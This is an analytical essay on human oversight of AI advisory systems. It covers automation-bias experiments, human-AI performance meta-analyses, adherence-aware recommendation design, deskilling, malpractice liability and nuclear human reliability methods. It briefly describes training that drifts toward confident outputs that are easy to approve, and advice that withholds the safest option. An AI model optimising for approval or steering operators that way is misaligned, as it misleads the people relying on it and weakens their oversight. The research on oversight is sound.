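Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on experience, an earlier study that Sánchez describes in detail. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

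Wrong AI suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the very experienced. Experience helped, but the very experienced still got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than in clinical products, and no patient depended on the answers, so these figures are not estimates of how often radiologists are misled in practice.

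A later experiment found that experience gave stronger protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested readers on brain blood vessel scans, including some with false AI marks. Without the AI, inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of the scans with false marks as unremarkable, but with it they rated only 23.3 percent that way. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 46.7 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3 percent. But the experiment had only nine readers, and each percentage comes from 30 readings, so it can't establish that experts are immune to false marks.

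Both experiments tested suggestions that operators could see and question, but when the AI misses a hazard, there is no mark to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI. The study was small and used cases chosen to contain many errors, but it directly tests the assumption that the haemorrhage detector's hazard log relied on most, that clinicians find what the software misses.

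Training in AI may not be enough either. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received language-model suggestions containing serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm, but it does show that users' training is not sufficient evidence that a safeguard works. In another experiment in the review, physicians were told that the same wrong advice came from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. At least some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

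### When people and AI do better together

The experiments described so far were designed to expose failures. Vaccaro and colleagues took a broader view by pooling 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, as Hedges' g.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23) but clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64). The typical system therefore failed the first of Schlicker and colleagues' criteria and met the second. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people (g = −0.54), but it beat both when the people were better (g = 0.46).

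One set of experiments in the analysis, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows the contrast with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90 percent accuracy on the bird images, people must have been right on at least 63 percent of the images that the AI got wrong. With the hotel reviews, they rejected good advice more often than they corrected bad advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

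Campagner and colleagues draw on seven clinical case studies to describe a related "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI can erode people's willingness to correct it. Part of the effect can be explained without psychology, because under the formula people can outperform a very accurate AI only if they follow almost all of its advice. To show that willingness has eroded, a tester would have to find that o falls as the AI gets better. Campagner and colleagues also find that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, even with some automation bias, as long as they tend to err on different cases.

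The pessimistic average may partly reflect how researchers run experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment was a single session with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback.

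Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30), but its uncertainty range was −0.18 to 0.48 and it rested on only 24 of the 370 measurements. No experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern. Feedback also wasn't enough for the physicians who treated fictitious patients. It probably helps most when it shows whether the advice was right, which a single patient's recovery doesn't.

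Feedback in the experiment should match the feedback operators get at work. A night-shift clinician who never hears what happened to transferred patients will learn differently from a participant who sees the correct answer after every case.

Some recent work does meet the first criterion. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, and every method tested started from a conventional algorithm's recommendation. People who also had a language model's advice scored 0.534 on average. This was about 10 percent higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two alternatives, which were people without the model and the model without people. Ordering stock is very different from working in a control room, but the result shows that people can improve on a capable AI even when it has already been given the same algorithm's recommendation.

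Some large medical trials meet the second criterion. In the Swedish mammography trial mentioned at the start, doctors found more cancers with AI support. According to Sánchez, sensitivity was 80.5 percent with the AI and 73.8 percent with standard double reading, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software marked possible growths on the live video. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. Sánchez hypothesizes that this kind of advice works because a doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it. Checking a proposed diagnosis, by contrast, takes nearly as much reasoning as making one.

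Operators can also benefit from advice that they neither follow nor fully reject. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a grid of fluid volumes and doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Some chose a square next to the one the AI had mentioned. Whether they did so depended on the quality of the advice, and this helped preserve the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor. A test that recorded only "followed" or "overrode" would have counted those choices as overrides. Similarly, an operator using the gas-plant adviser might cut the feed by slightly more than the recommended amount.

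### When operators stop using the system

All of these experiments presented the advice to participants, but people at work can choose not to use the device that provides it. TRICORDER, a trial in British general practice, shows how much this can matter.

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope*, randomly assigned 96 medical practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Together the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients. The stethoscope records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms use the recording to report whether the patient may have heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease.

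After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had not detected more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.02. The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, an average of about one each per month.

Imperial College London, which led the trial, attributes the result mainly to inconsistent use. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the college's account of the trial, one of the researchers explains that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and worked poorly with the electronic health records. False alarms may also have contributed. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, two thirds of the people the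 device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

The researchers also compared patients examined with the stethoscope with similar patients in the other practices. Clinicians detected heart failure 2.33 times as often and atrial fibrillation 3.45 times as often among the examined patients. This comparison suggests that the device works when people use it, but it is much weaker evidence than the main result. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that the analysis covered only about half of the patients who had the examination, because the researchers couldn't link the records of the rest. Clinicians also chose whom to examine. If they used the device when they already suspected a heart problem, those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway, and matching on recorded characteristics can't fully correct for unrecorded suspicions.

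A second stethoscope study avoided the problem of uptake by having trained study coordinators operate the AI device instead of the GPs. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* reports that sensitivity for significant valve disease was 92.3 percent with the AI stethoscope and 46.2 percent with an ordinary one, but only 13 of the 357 patients had the disease. The study measured what the device can detect when it is operated by people whose job is to use it.

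An assessor can add non-use to the accuracy formula. If operators use the system in a share u of cases, then

overall accuracy = u × accuracy of the pair + (1 − u) × accuracy of the unaided operator,

provided that they don't choose unusually easy or hard cases for it. In the earlier example, the pair was right on 89 percent of cases and the operator alone on 80 percent. If operators consult the AI in one case out of five, overall accuracy is 81.8 percent, and most of the benefit that the laboratory measured has disappeared. A single session can't estimate u, because the participants have come in order to use the AI. That takes months of workplace logs, which also have to count the consultations in which nobody picked up the device.

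## Designing advice and override procedures for the people who use them

Once testers know how often operators follow a piece of advice, designers can use that rate to decide what the system should recommend. They can also change the conditions that lead operators to reject good advice or follow bad advice.

### The best action and the best advice

The expected harm from giving a piece of advice is

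adherence × harm if followed + (1 − adherence) × harm of the operator's own choice.

Suppose that in one situation the operator's own choice leads to harm in 10 percent of cases. The adviser could recommend action A or action B, but operators often reject A, perhaps because it means shutting down a whole unit.

| Advice | Harm if followed | Adherence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4% |
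| B | 2% | 90% | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8% |

Although A is the better action, recommending B is safer until more than 80 percent of operators follow a recommendation to take A. A plant manager can use the formula's threshold to judge whether training could plausibly raise compliance that far.

The weak point is the 10 percent figure, which should be the harm rate in the cases where operators reject the advice. That rate may differ from their average. If they reject A mainly when they have information the software lacks, their own choices might cause harm in only 2 percent of those cases. If the same holds for B, the expected harm is 1.6 percent for A and 2.0 percent for B, so A is the better advice after all. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71 percent of the time, which cut profitability by 5.8 percent overall but raised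 it for products in the growth stage.

If operators followed A and B equally often, A would always be the better advice for a single decision. Adherence can still matter when one decision leads to another, the case Grand-Clément and Pauphilet analyse. In an invented example, a two-step plan leads to harm in 1 percent of cases if the operator completes it, but in 40 percent if the operator stops halfway. A one-step plan leads to harm in 4 percent of cases if followed. Operators follow each step with the same probability θ, and those who reject the first step face the usual 10 percent risk. The two-step plan is the better advice only if θ is above about 92 percent. Below about 77 percent, it is worse than giving no advice.

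Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that standard methods can compute the best recommendations for a given adherence level θ. As θ changes, the best recommendations stay the same over a range and then switch, as they do at 92 percent in the example. The researchers advise developers to run an "adherence-robustness analysis" before deployment, checking how the system performs over a range of adherence levels. This is useful even without a good estimate of θ, because the same advice may be best over the whole plausible range.

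In the packing warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software recommended a box size for each order but did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers sometimes chose smaller boxes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations workers were more likely than not to overrule, and changed those. Non-adherence fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. A wrong box does little harm, but the experiment shows that predicting overrides can improve results with real workers.

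### Learning when to say nothing

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms for an adviser that doesn't know in advance how likely its users are to follow its advice. In their model, this likelihood can vary with the situation and the advice. The adviser can also "defer", which means it gives no advice and the person does what they usually do.

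One algorithm starts by assuming that people follow all advice. It works out the best advice on that assumption, gives it during one run of the task, and records each situation, recommendation, action and reward. It then lowers its adherence estimates where people ignored the advice, setting each to the highest value consistent with the data, and repeats the process. Starting with estimates that are too high works because greater adherence never reduces the best result the adviser can achieve. If a recommendation looks good only because its estimated adherence is too high, the algorithm tries it and uses the new data to correct the estimate.

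A second algorithm can learn to give advice sparingly. It subtracts a penalty, β, for every piece of advice, so it gives advice only where good advice from then on would gain at least β over giving none for the rest of the task. A user who can't put a number on β can set a limit instead, such as three recommendations per run.

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithms on two simple video games with simulated players. In one, the player steers a bird past walls to collect stars. The simulated players followed most advice with probability 0.9, but they followed the more aggressive instruction to climb two cells with probability 0.7. With a penalty of 0.3, a player who was good at collecting stars and bad at avoiding walls received almost all of its advice in the parts of the course with walls.

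A hospital couldn't use this method on patients as it stands, because the algorithm learns partly by giving poor advice and observing the results. It would have to learn in a simulator or from existing records. The model also assumes that people's habits and adherence stay fixed, and that withholding advice has no effect on them. Real operators may take the absence of advice to mean that all is well, so the screen would need a separate "advice withheld" status.

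Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), the decision maker can have private information, so always following the recommendation is no longer ideal. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (2024) covers systems that have only partial data about the situation. Both are closer to the situation of a clinician who has examined the patient when the software has only a scan.

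### Could acceptable advice mislead the operator?

An operator who sees "Recommended: B" will probably assume that B is the safest action the software has identified, but in the example it isn't. The 40 percent of operators who would have followed A now face twice the harm, although the average harm falls. They might reasonably object that the software withheld the better option because of how other people behave.

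Doctors make similar compromises. The World Health Organization notes that only about half of patients with chronic illnesses keep to their treatment long term, so a doctor may prescribe a slightly weaker drug that is easier to take. But the doctor can explain that choice, and the patient can ask for the stronger drug.

Adjusting the facts shown to operators would be worse than adjusting the recommendation. If operators give warnings half the weight they deserve, a designer could compensate by displaying a 20 percent risk as 40 percent. An operator who weighs warnings correctly would then overreact, and anyone who discovered the practice would have good reason to distrust every later figure.

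Another danger is that developers will start to reward acceptance itself. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve outputs without much scrutiny, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training then favours confident summaries that are easy to approve. The expected-harm formula doesn't reward acceptance, since advice that everyone follows still scores badly if it causes harm. But harm is often harder to record than acceptance, so a development team could easily drift from reducing harm to increasing acceptance.

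These objections limit how adherence-aware advice can be presented, but they don't rule it out. The screen could show "Safest: A. If you can't do A: B", with honest risk figures for both. Operators may follow A less often when B is beside it, so the developer should test the combined display separately. The developer should also find out why people reject A before giving up on it. The Alibaba packers were sometimes right to reject the software's advice, and when operators are right, the developer should correct the software.

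### Independent evidence and enough time

Better advice will still sometimes be wrong, so operators need to be able to override it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgement. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but it proposes measurable warning signs, including review time, override rates and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch.

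Operators need evidence that doesn't come from the AI or its inputs to have good grounds for an override. If the gas-plant adviser uses both pressure sensors, an operator who checks them sees only data the adviser has already used. The designer could reserve one sensor for the operator, but the adviser would be less accurate without that sensor's data. If operators override no more often when the reserved sensor contradicts the advice than when it agrees, they probably aren't using the sensor.

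A minimum review period can protect time for checking. At the haemorrhage detector's field accuracy, 10,000 scans produce about 973 marks, so two protected minutes per mark would take about 32 hours of radiologists' time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise for more complex cases. Either pattern could mean that people have stopped looking, or that they have become faster at the work. Planted errors can help distinguish these two explanations.

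### Authority and legal risk

Operators also need the right to override without asking first, and managers shouldn't penalise them for lost output when they use it. Some bad overrides will then go through before anyone can stop them. To check whether operators have this right in practice, a deployer can compare their first judgements with their final decisions. If operators on one manager's shifts repeatedly disagree with the advice and then follow it anyway, while those on other shifts don't, the manager's influence is a more likely explanation than the evidence.

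Courts may put pressure on operators too. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026). Its main finding comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the details. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed and another group of 682 about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case. These are the results for the brain bleed, except for one version in which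 the AI found the bleed and jurors learned its error rate:

| Version | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the cancer case, 78.7 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false. A hospital that knows its system's error rates may therefore defend its staff better. The haemorrhage detector's field figures would help the radiologist even more, since nearly 79 percent of its marks were false.

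The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment measured the penalty for a mistaken override. But a radiologist can't know in advance which overrides are mistaken, so the penalty could affect all of them. In the earlier worked example, if the operator's loss from a miss after a warning rose in the same proportion as the verdicts did (from 56 to 73 percent), the threshold for overriding would fall from 0.54 to about 0.42.

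Doctors who follow wrong advice seem to fare better legally than those who reject correct advice, or at least no worse. In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist who agreed with a wrong all-clear lost half the time, while the one who rejected a correct warning lost nearly three quarters of the time. Two experiments on treatment advice found a similar pattern. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or non-standard care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

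*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision about a cancer patient's chemotherapy dose.

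| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Average rating, US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 |

All three groups rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the advice was non-standard, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent, although the test could rule out only a medium or larger difference. Doctors who accepted advice that led to harm were therefore never rated as clearly less reasonable than those who rejected it.

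None of these participants sat on a real jury, heard lawyers or deliberated with others. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors who follow bad advice but not those who override good advice would make overriding relatively riskier.

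A change in workflow may reduce perceived liability. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7 percent of participants judged that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. When the radiologist had also read it beforehand, 52.9 percent did. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the counts as 106 of 142 and 74 of 140. AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, notes that it is unknown whether a double reading also helps when the AI misses the abnormality. It could even count against a doctor who recorded a correct first reading and then deferred to the AI.

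### A safe fallback

Operators may follow advice they distrust if their alternatives are poor. In the example with A and B, the operator's own choice has an expected harm of 10 percent. If better manual procedures cut this to 5 percent, the overall expected harm would fall from 6.4 to 3.4 percent with advice A and from 2.8 to 2.3 percent with advice B, without any change to the software.

For the gas plant, the fallback might be a fixed feed cut that is safe in almost any condition and gives the operator time to investigate, though each use reduces production. A hospital might keep a second radiologist on call, which costs salary. Staff also need to practise using the fallback. If they take longer than the permitted time to regain control in a drill with the adviser switched off, they cannot rely on it. Another bad sign is a log in which operators write that they doubted the advice but had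 no alternative.

### Does using AI erode the skill to override it?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who accept a machine's output look for evidence and compare explanations less often, so they get worse at both and catch fewer of the machine's errors.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an AI agent takes a series of actions that the user must authorise. This is a fair reply for agents, the paper's subject, but it is weaker for an advisory system that marks one region on a scan, because the radiologist still evaluates a result.

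The best-known direct evidence on whether using AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors before and after their clinics began to use AI that marks possible growths. Sánchez reports that in examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published criticisms. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and there were only 19 doctors. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

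A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
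|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided results changed significantly. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide. It runs from about 23 percent, which would be a loss nearly as large as the Polish one, to about 31 percent, which would be a gain. These doctors also did not measurably benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

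The two studies also measured unaided work at different times. Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were using AI in other examinations, and Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the AI was removed. Together, the results suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. That would be good for the doctors, but it would help a safety case less, because AI failures happen while people are still using the AI.

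Shorter experiments show that using AI can impair unaided work almost immediately. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 participants worked on reading-comprehension problems, some with AI until the researchers removed it for the last three. Those who had used AI solved 76 percent of these three problems, compared with 89 percent for those who had never had it. The AI group also skipped more problems, so part of the effect may be reduced effort. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people told to adopt AI output in a writing session reasoned worse without it 20 minutes later than people who had never used it. People who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not reason worse than those who had never used it.

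Neither result shows that professionals lose skill over years. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim by Mitchell and colleagues, that AI use can reduce unaided performance in some conditions. Nobody has established how large or lasting the effect is in skilled work, but there is enough evidence to justify measuring it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. In the earlier example, operators were right on 80 percent of cases alone and 89 percent with the AI, so working unaided on one case in 20 would lower overall accuracy by 0.45 percentage points. A hospital can avoid most of that loss by hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has committed to a reading, then showing it before anyone acts. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed effects on accuracy in the experiments above. If the radiologist's initial readings became less accurate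 on cases of similar difficulty, that would be a sign that skill is fading.

### The override log

Keeping these records lets a deployer check whether the operator model still fits. An entry for the gas-plant adviser might look like this:

| Record | Invented entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | 02:14: "Probably a faulty sensor. No cut." | Shows whether the advice changed anything |
| Advice | 02:15: cut feed by 30%. Software version and screen contents attached. | Shows what the operator was responding to |
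| Final decision | 02:17: cut feed by 20% | Gives adherence and response time |
| Reason | "Second sensor is rising too, but 30% would stop the compressor." | Separates informed overrides from fear, haste or confusion |
| Outcome | Pressure peaked at 9.6 bar. Inspection found a blocked valve. | Shows who was right |

The log can distort behaviour. If only overrides require a written reason, busy operators have an incentive to accept the advice because overriding it is more work. It is fairer to ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the numbers. If managers use override rates in performance reviews, operators will probably produce the rates managers want, and managers will learn little from them.

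The record of an outcome should include the cause as well as the result. Pressure falls after the operator cuts the feed whether or not the warning was right, but the blocked valve proves there was a hazard. Reviewers also need to check cases where nothing seemed to happen, because a bleed missed by both the software and the radiologist leaves no disagreement to investigate. Such checks require many cases. In the earlier calculation, radiologists who found 80 percent of the unmarked bleeds would still miss about 13 in 10,000 scans. To rule out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence, a reviewer would have to reread about 2,100 unmarked scans and find no missed bleeds.

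### When to re-estimate the model

Some changes make old estimates unreliable at once:

| Change | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New software version, alarm threshold or sensor | Accuracy of the advice, then how operators respond to it |
| Different patients, raw materials or hazard rate | How likely a warning is to be right |
| New screen, wording or choice of recommended action | Adherence and response time |
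| New staff, training, shifts or workload | Adherence, response time and unaided accuracy |
| New liability rules, targets or managers | Willingness to override |
| New or withdrawn fallback | Harm of the operator's own choice |
| Accident, near miss or well-known AI error | Adherence, soon afterwards and again some months later |

The third row includes adherence-aware advice itself. If the designer replaces A with B because the model predicts 90 percent adherence, the first months with B test that prediction.

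The log can also help the deployer detect changes that nobody announced. Suppose operators normally override 10 percent of 200 recommendations a month. The count will usually stay between 12 and 28 by chance alone, so the deployer should investigate a month with 5 or 35 overrides. But the count can also stay steady while the advice gets much worse. If the AI's accuracy drops from 90 to 60 percent and operators still accept nine recommendations in ten, right or wrong, the log will still show 20 overrides, while the number of wrong recommendations they accept rises from 18 to 72. The deployer therefore has to track the accuracy of the advice separately from the override rate.

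## Why formal operator models are rarely written

All this upkeep requires an operator model, and for most AI advisory systems probably nobody has written one. The evidence for this is indirect, because there seems to be no published count of how many safety cases include a prediction of what operators will do. To make one, a researcher would have to collect a fair sample of safety cases, many of which are confidential, and check each for a predicted rate of correct override.

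The indirect evidence is better for rules than for practice. None of the laws, standards and guides compared earlier requires such a rate. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, reviews decision frameworks for power grids, railways and air traffic, and describes cognitive and ethical dimensions as "often absent" from formal system design. But it gives no count, and the remark introduces the paper's own framework, which includes those dimensions. Some companies may also have unpublished operator models.

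Measurements of operators, by contrast, are common. Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 suitable experiments from three and a half years alone. It seems rare for anyone to turn such measurements into a prediction that a safety case relies on.

### The nuclear counterexample

Nuclear engineers have made such predictions for over forty years. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how often different combinations of failures would damage a reactor's core. Many of these combinations include an operator who fails to do something, so the calculation needs a probability for that failure, which engineers estimate using human reliability analysis (HRA).

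The classic method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in its final form in 1983. The analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up each step's error probability in a table, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

THERP also covers dependence, where one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose a second operator would miss a fault with probability P when working alone. If their dependence on the first operator is "high", this probability rises to (1 + P)/2 once the first operator has missed the fault. A checker who would miss one fault in 100 alone then misses about half of the faults that the first operator missed. A safety case that multiplies two people's error rates as if they worked independently can therefore greatly underestimate the chance that both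 miss a fault.

A newer method, set out in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), divides an action into five functions: detecting the cues, understanding them, deciding, executing the decision and coordinating with other teams. For each function,

probability of failure = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R.

The base probability depends on how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each weight w is how many times more often people err under some other condition, such as noise or fatigue. R lowers the error probability to account for chances to notice and correct a mistake, and R = 1 means no reduction.

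In one NRC example, a reactor's steam generators have lost their water supply and can no longer carry away the reactor's heat. The operators have to start "feed and bleed", which means pumping cold water into the reactor and letting hot water out through relief valves.

| Function | Base probability | Adjustment | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.003 (several signals compete for attention) | None | 0.003 |
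| Understanding | 0.001 | None | 0.001 |
| Decision | 0.001 | × 1.2 for emotional stress | 0.0012 |
| Execution | 0.001 (many steps) | × 3 for time pressure | 0.003 |

Coordination doesn't apply, because a single team does everything. The action fails if any function fails, so its probability of failure is

1 − (0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9988 × 0.997) ≈ 0.0082,

or about one in 120. The analyst calculates the risk of running out of time separately. The crew has about 20 minutes and needs 8 to 11, which adds only 0.00005.

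Some of these inputs depend on judgement. The NRC's analysts raised the time risk from about 0.00001 to 0.0035 by changing only the assumed shapes of the two time distributions. They were also unsure whether the procedure had "many" steps. Given both uncertainties, the overall estimate ranges from 0.0055 to 0.012. An older method, SPAR-H, gives 0.02.

The tables also assume that work is checked, because the NRC took them from data on people who check their own work or have colleagues to check it. An analyst who applied them in another field, for example to a radiologist working alone at night, would probably underestimate the error rate.

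### How accurate are these predictions?

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes two large tests in which analysts predicted how often licensed crews would fail at particular actions in a simulator. Fourteen crews took part in the international test and four in the US test.

The analysts mostly ranked the actions correctly by difficulty, but their estimates of failure probability varied widely. In the international study, even with the highest and lowest estimates removed, the rest differed by a factor of 30 to 100 in one group of scenarios and about 10 in another. Many teams also underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions, which made those actions look safer than they were. The simulator results couldn't establish the correct probabilities. When no crew failed at an action, the plausible failure probabilities still covered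 about a thousandfold range.

The choice of method explains only part of the disagreement. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had nine teams use four methods, with at least two teams per method. Teams using the same method still broke up tasks differently, estimated different times, and gave different amounts of credit for correcting a mistake. Sometimes they reached similar totals but disagreed about how much of the risk came from diagnosing the problem and how much from carrying out the response. A plant manager would need to know this split to decide whether to improve the displays or the procedures.

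An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can still separate an action that fails one time in ten from one that fails one time in 10,000. It can't show that a system just meets a limit. (Neither study tested IDHEAS-ECA, which came later.)

### Extending the methods to AI advice

As of December 2026, no regulator seems to have published a finding on whether these methods work for operators who receive AI advice. The NRC's recent publications are mostly about improving the existing method. In *IDHEAS-ECA Evaluations of SPAR Model Human Failure Events*, Smith (2025) reports that NRC staff re-evaluated several of the most risk-significant operator actions and recommended improvements to IDHEAS-ECA and its guidance. In July 2025 the NRC released *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA*, on the data behind the method, and in November it invited comments on guidance about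 dependence between successive actions.

Bye (2026) is fairly optimistic. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from the Halden project, an international control-room research programme, Bye argues that the person's role matters more than the technology behind the advice, so analysts can still use any method that starts from the person. Bye leaves many questions open, including whether operators would trust a language model's diagnosis when it was wrong and distrust it when it was right.

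This argument is convincing for the methods' structure but not for their numbers. An operator with an AI adviser still has to detect, understand, decide and act. But in the feed-and-bleed example, the analysts assumed the control-room readings were reliable. Suppose an adviser wrongly reports that the water supply is about to return, and this raises the probability of misunderstanding the situation from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The overall probability of failure then rises from 0.8 percent to about 11 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 percent figure, which is invented. To replace that figure, an analyst would need experiments on how crews respond to this adviser's mistakes.

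### What holds other fields back

Nuclear power and aviation help show which obstacles stop people from writing operator models and which only make the models less accurate.

One proposed cause is that developers and deployers share responsibility. The developer knows how often the software errs, the deployer knows the staff, and each can leave it to the other to predict how staff will use the advice. They may not notice that neither has done it, because they use the same words differently. Bye points out that engineers often use "trust" in an AI system to mean that its answers are reliable, so a developer who has demonstrated accuracy may wrongly believe that this has also settled the question of users' trust. In nuclear power, reactor designers, plant owners and regulators are also separate organisations, but in the United States the NRC keeps its own risk models of plants, which include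 failure probabilities for the operators. Regulators don't normally keep such a model of a hospital's radiology department.

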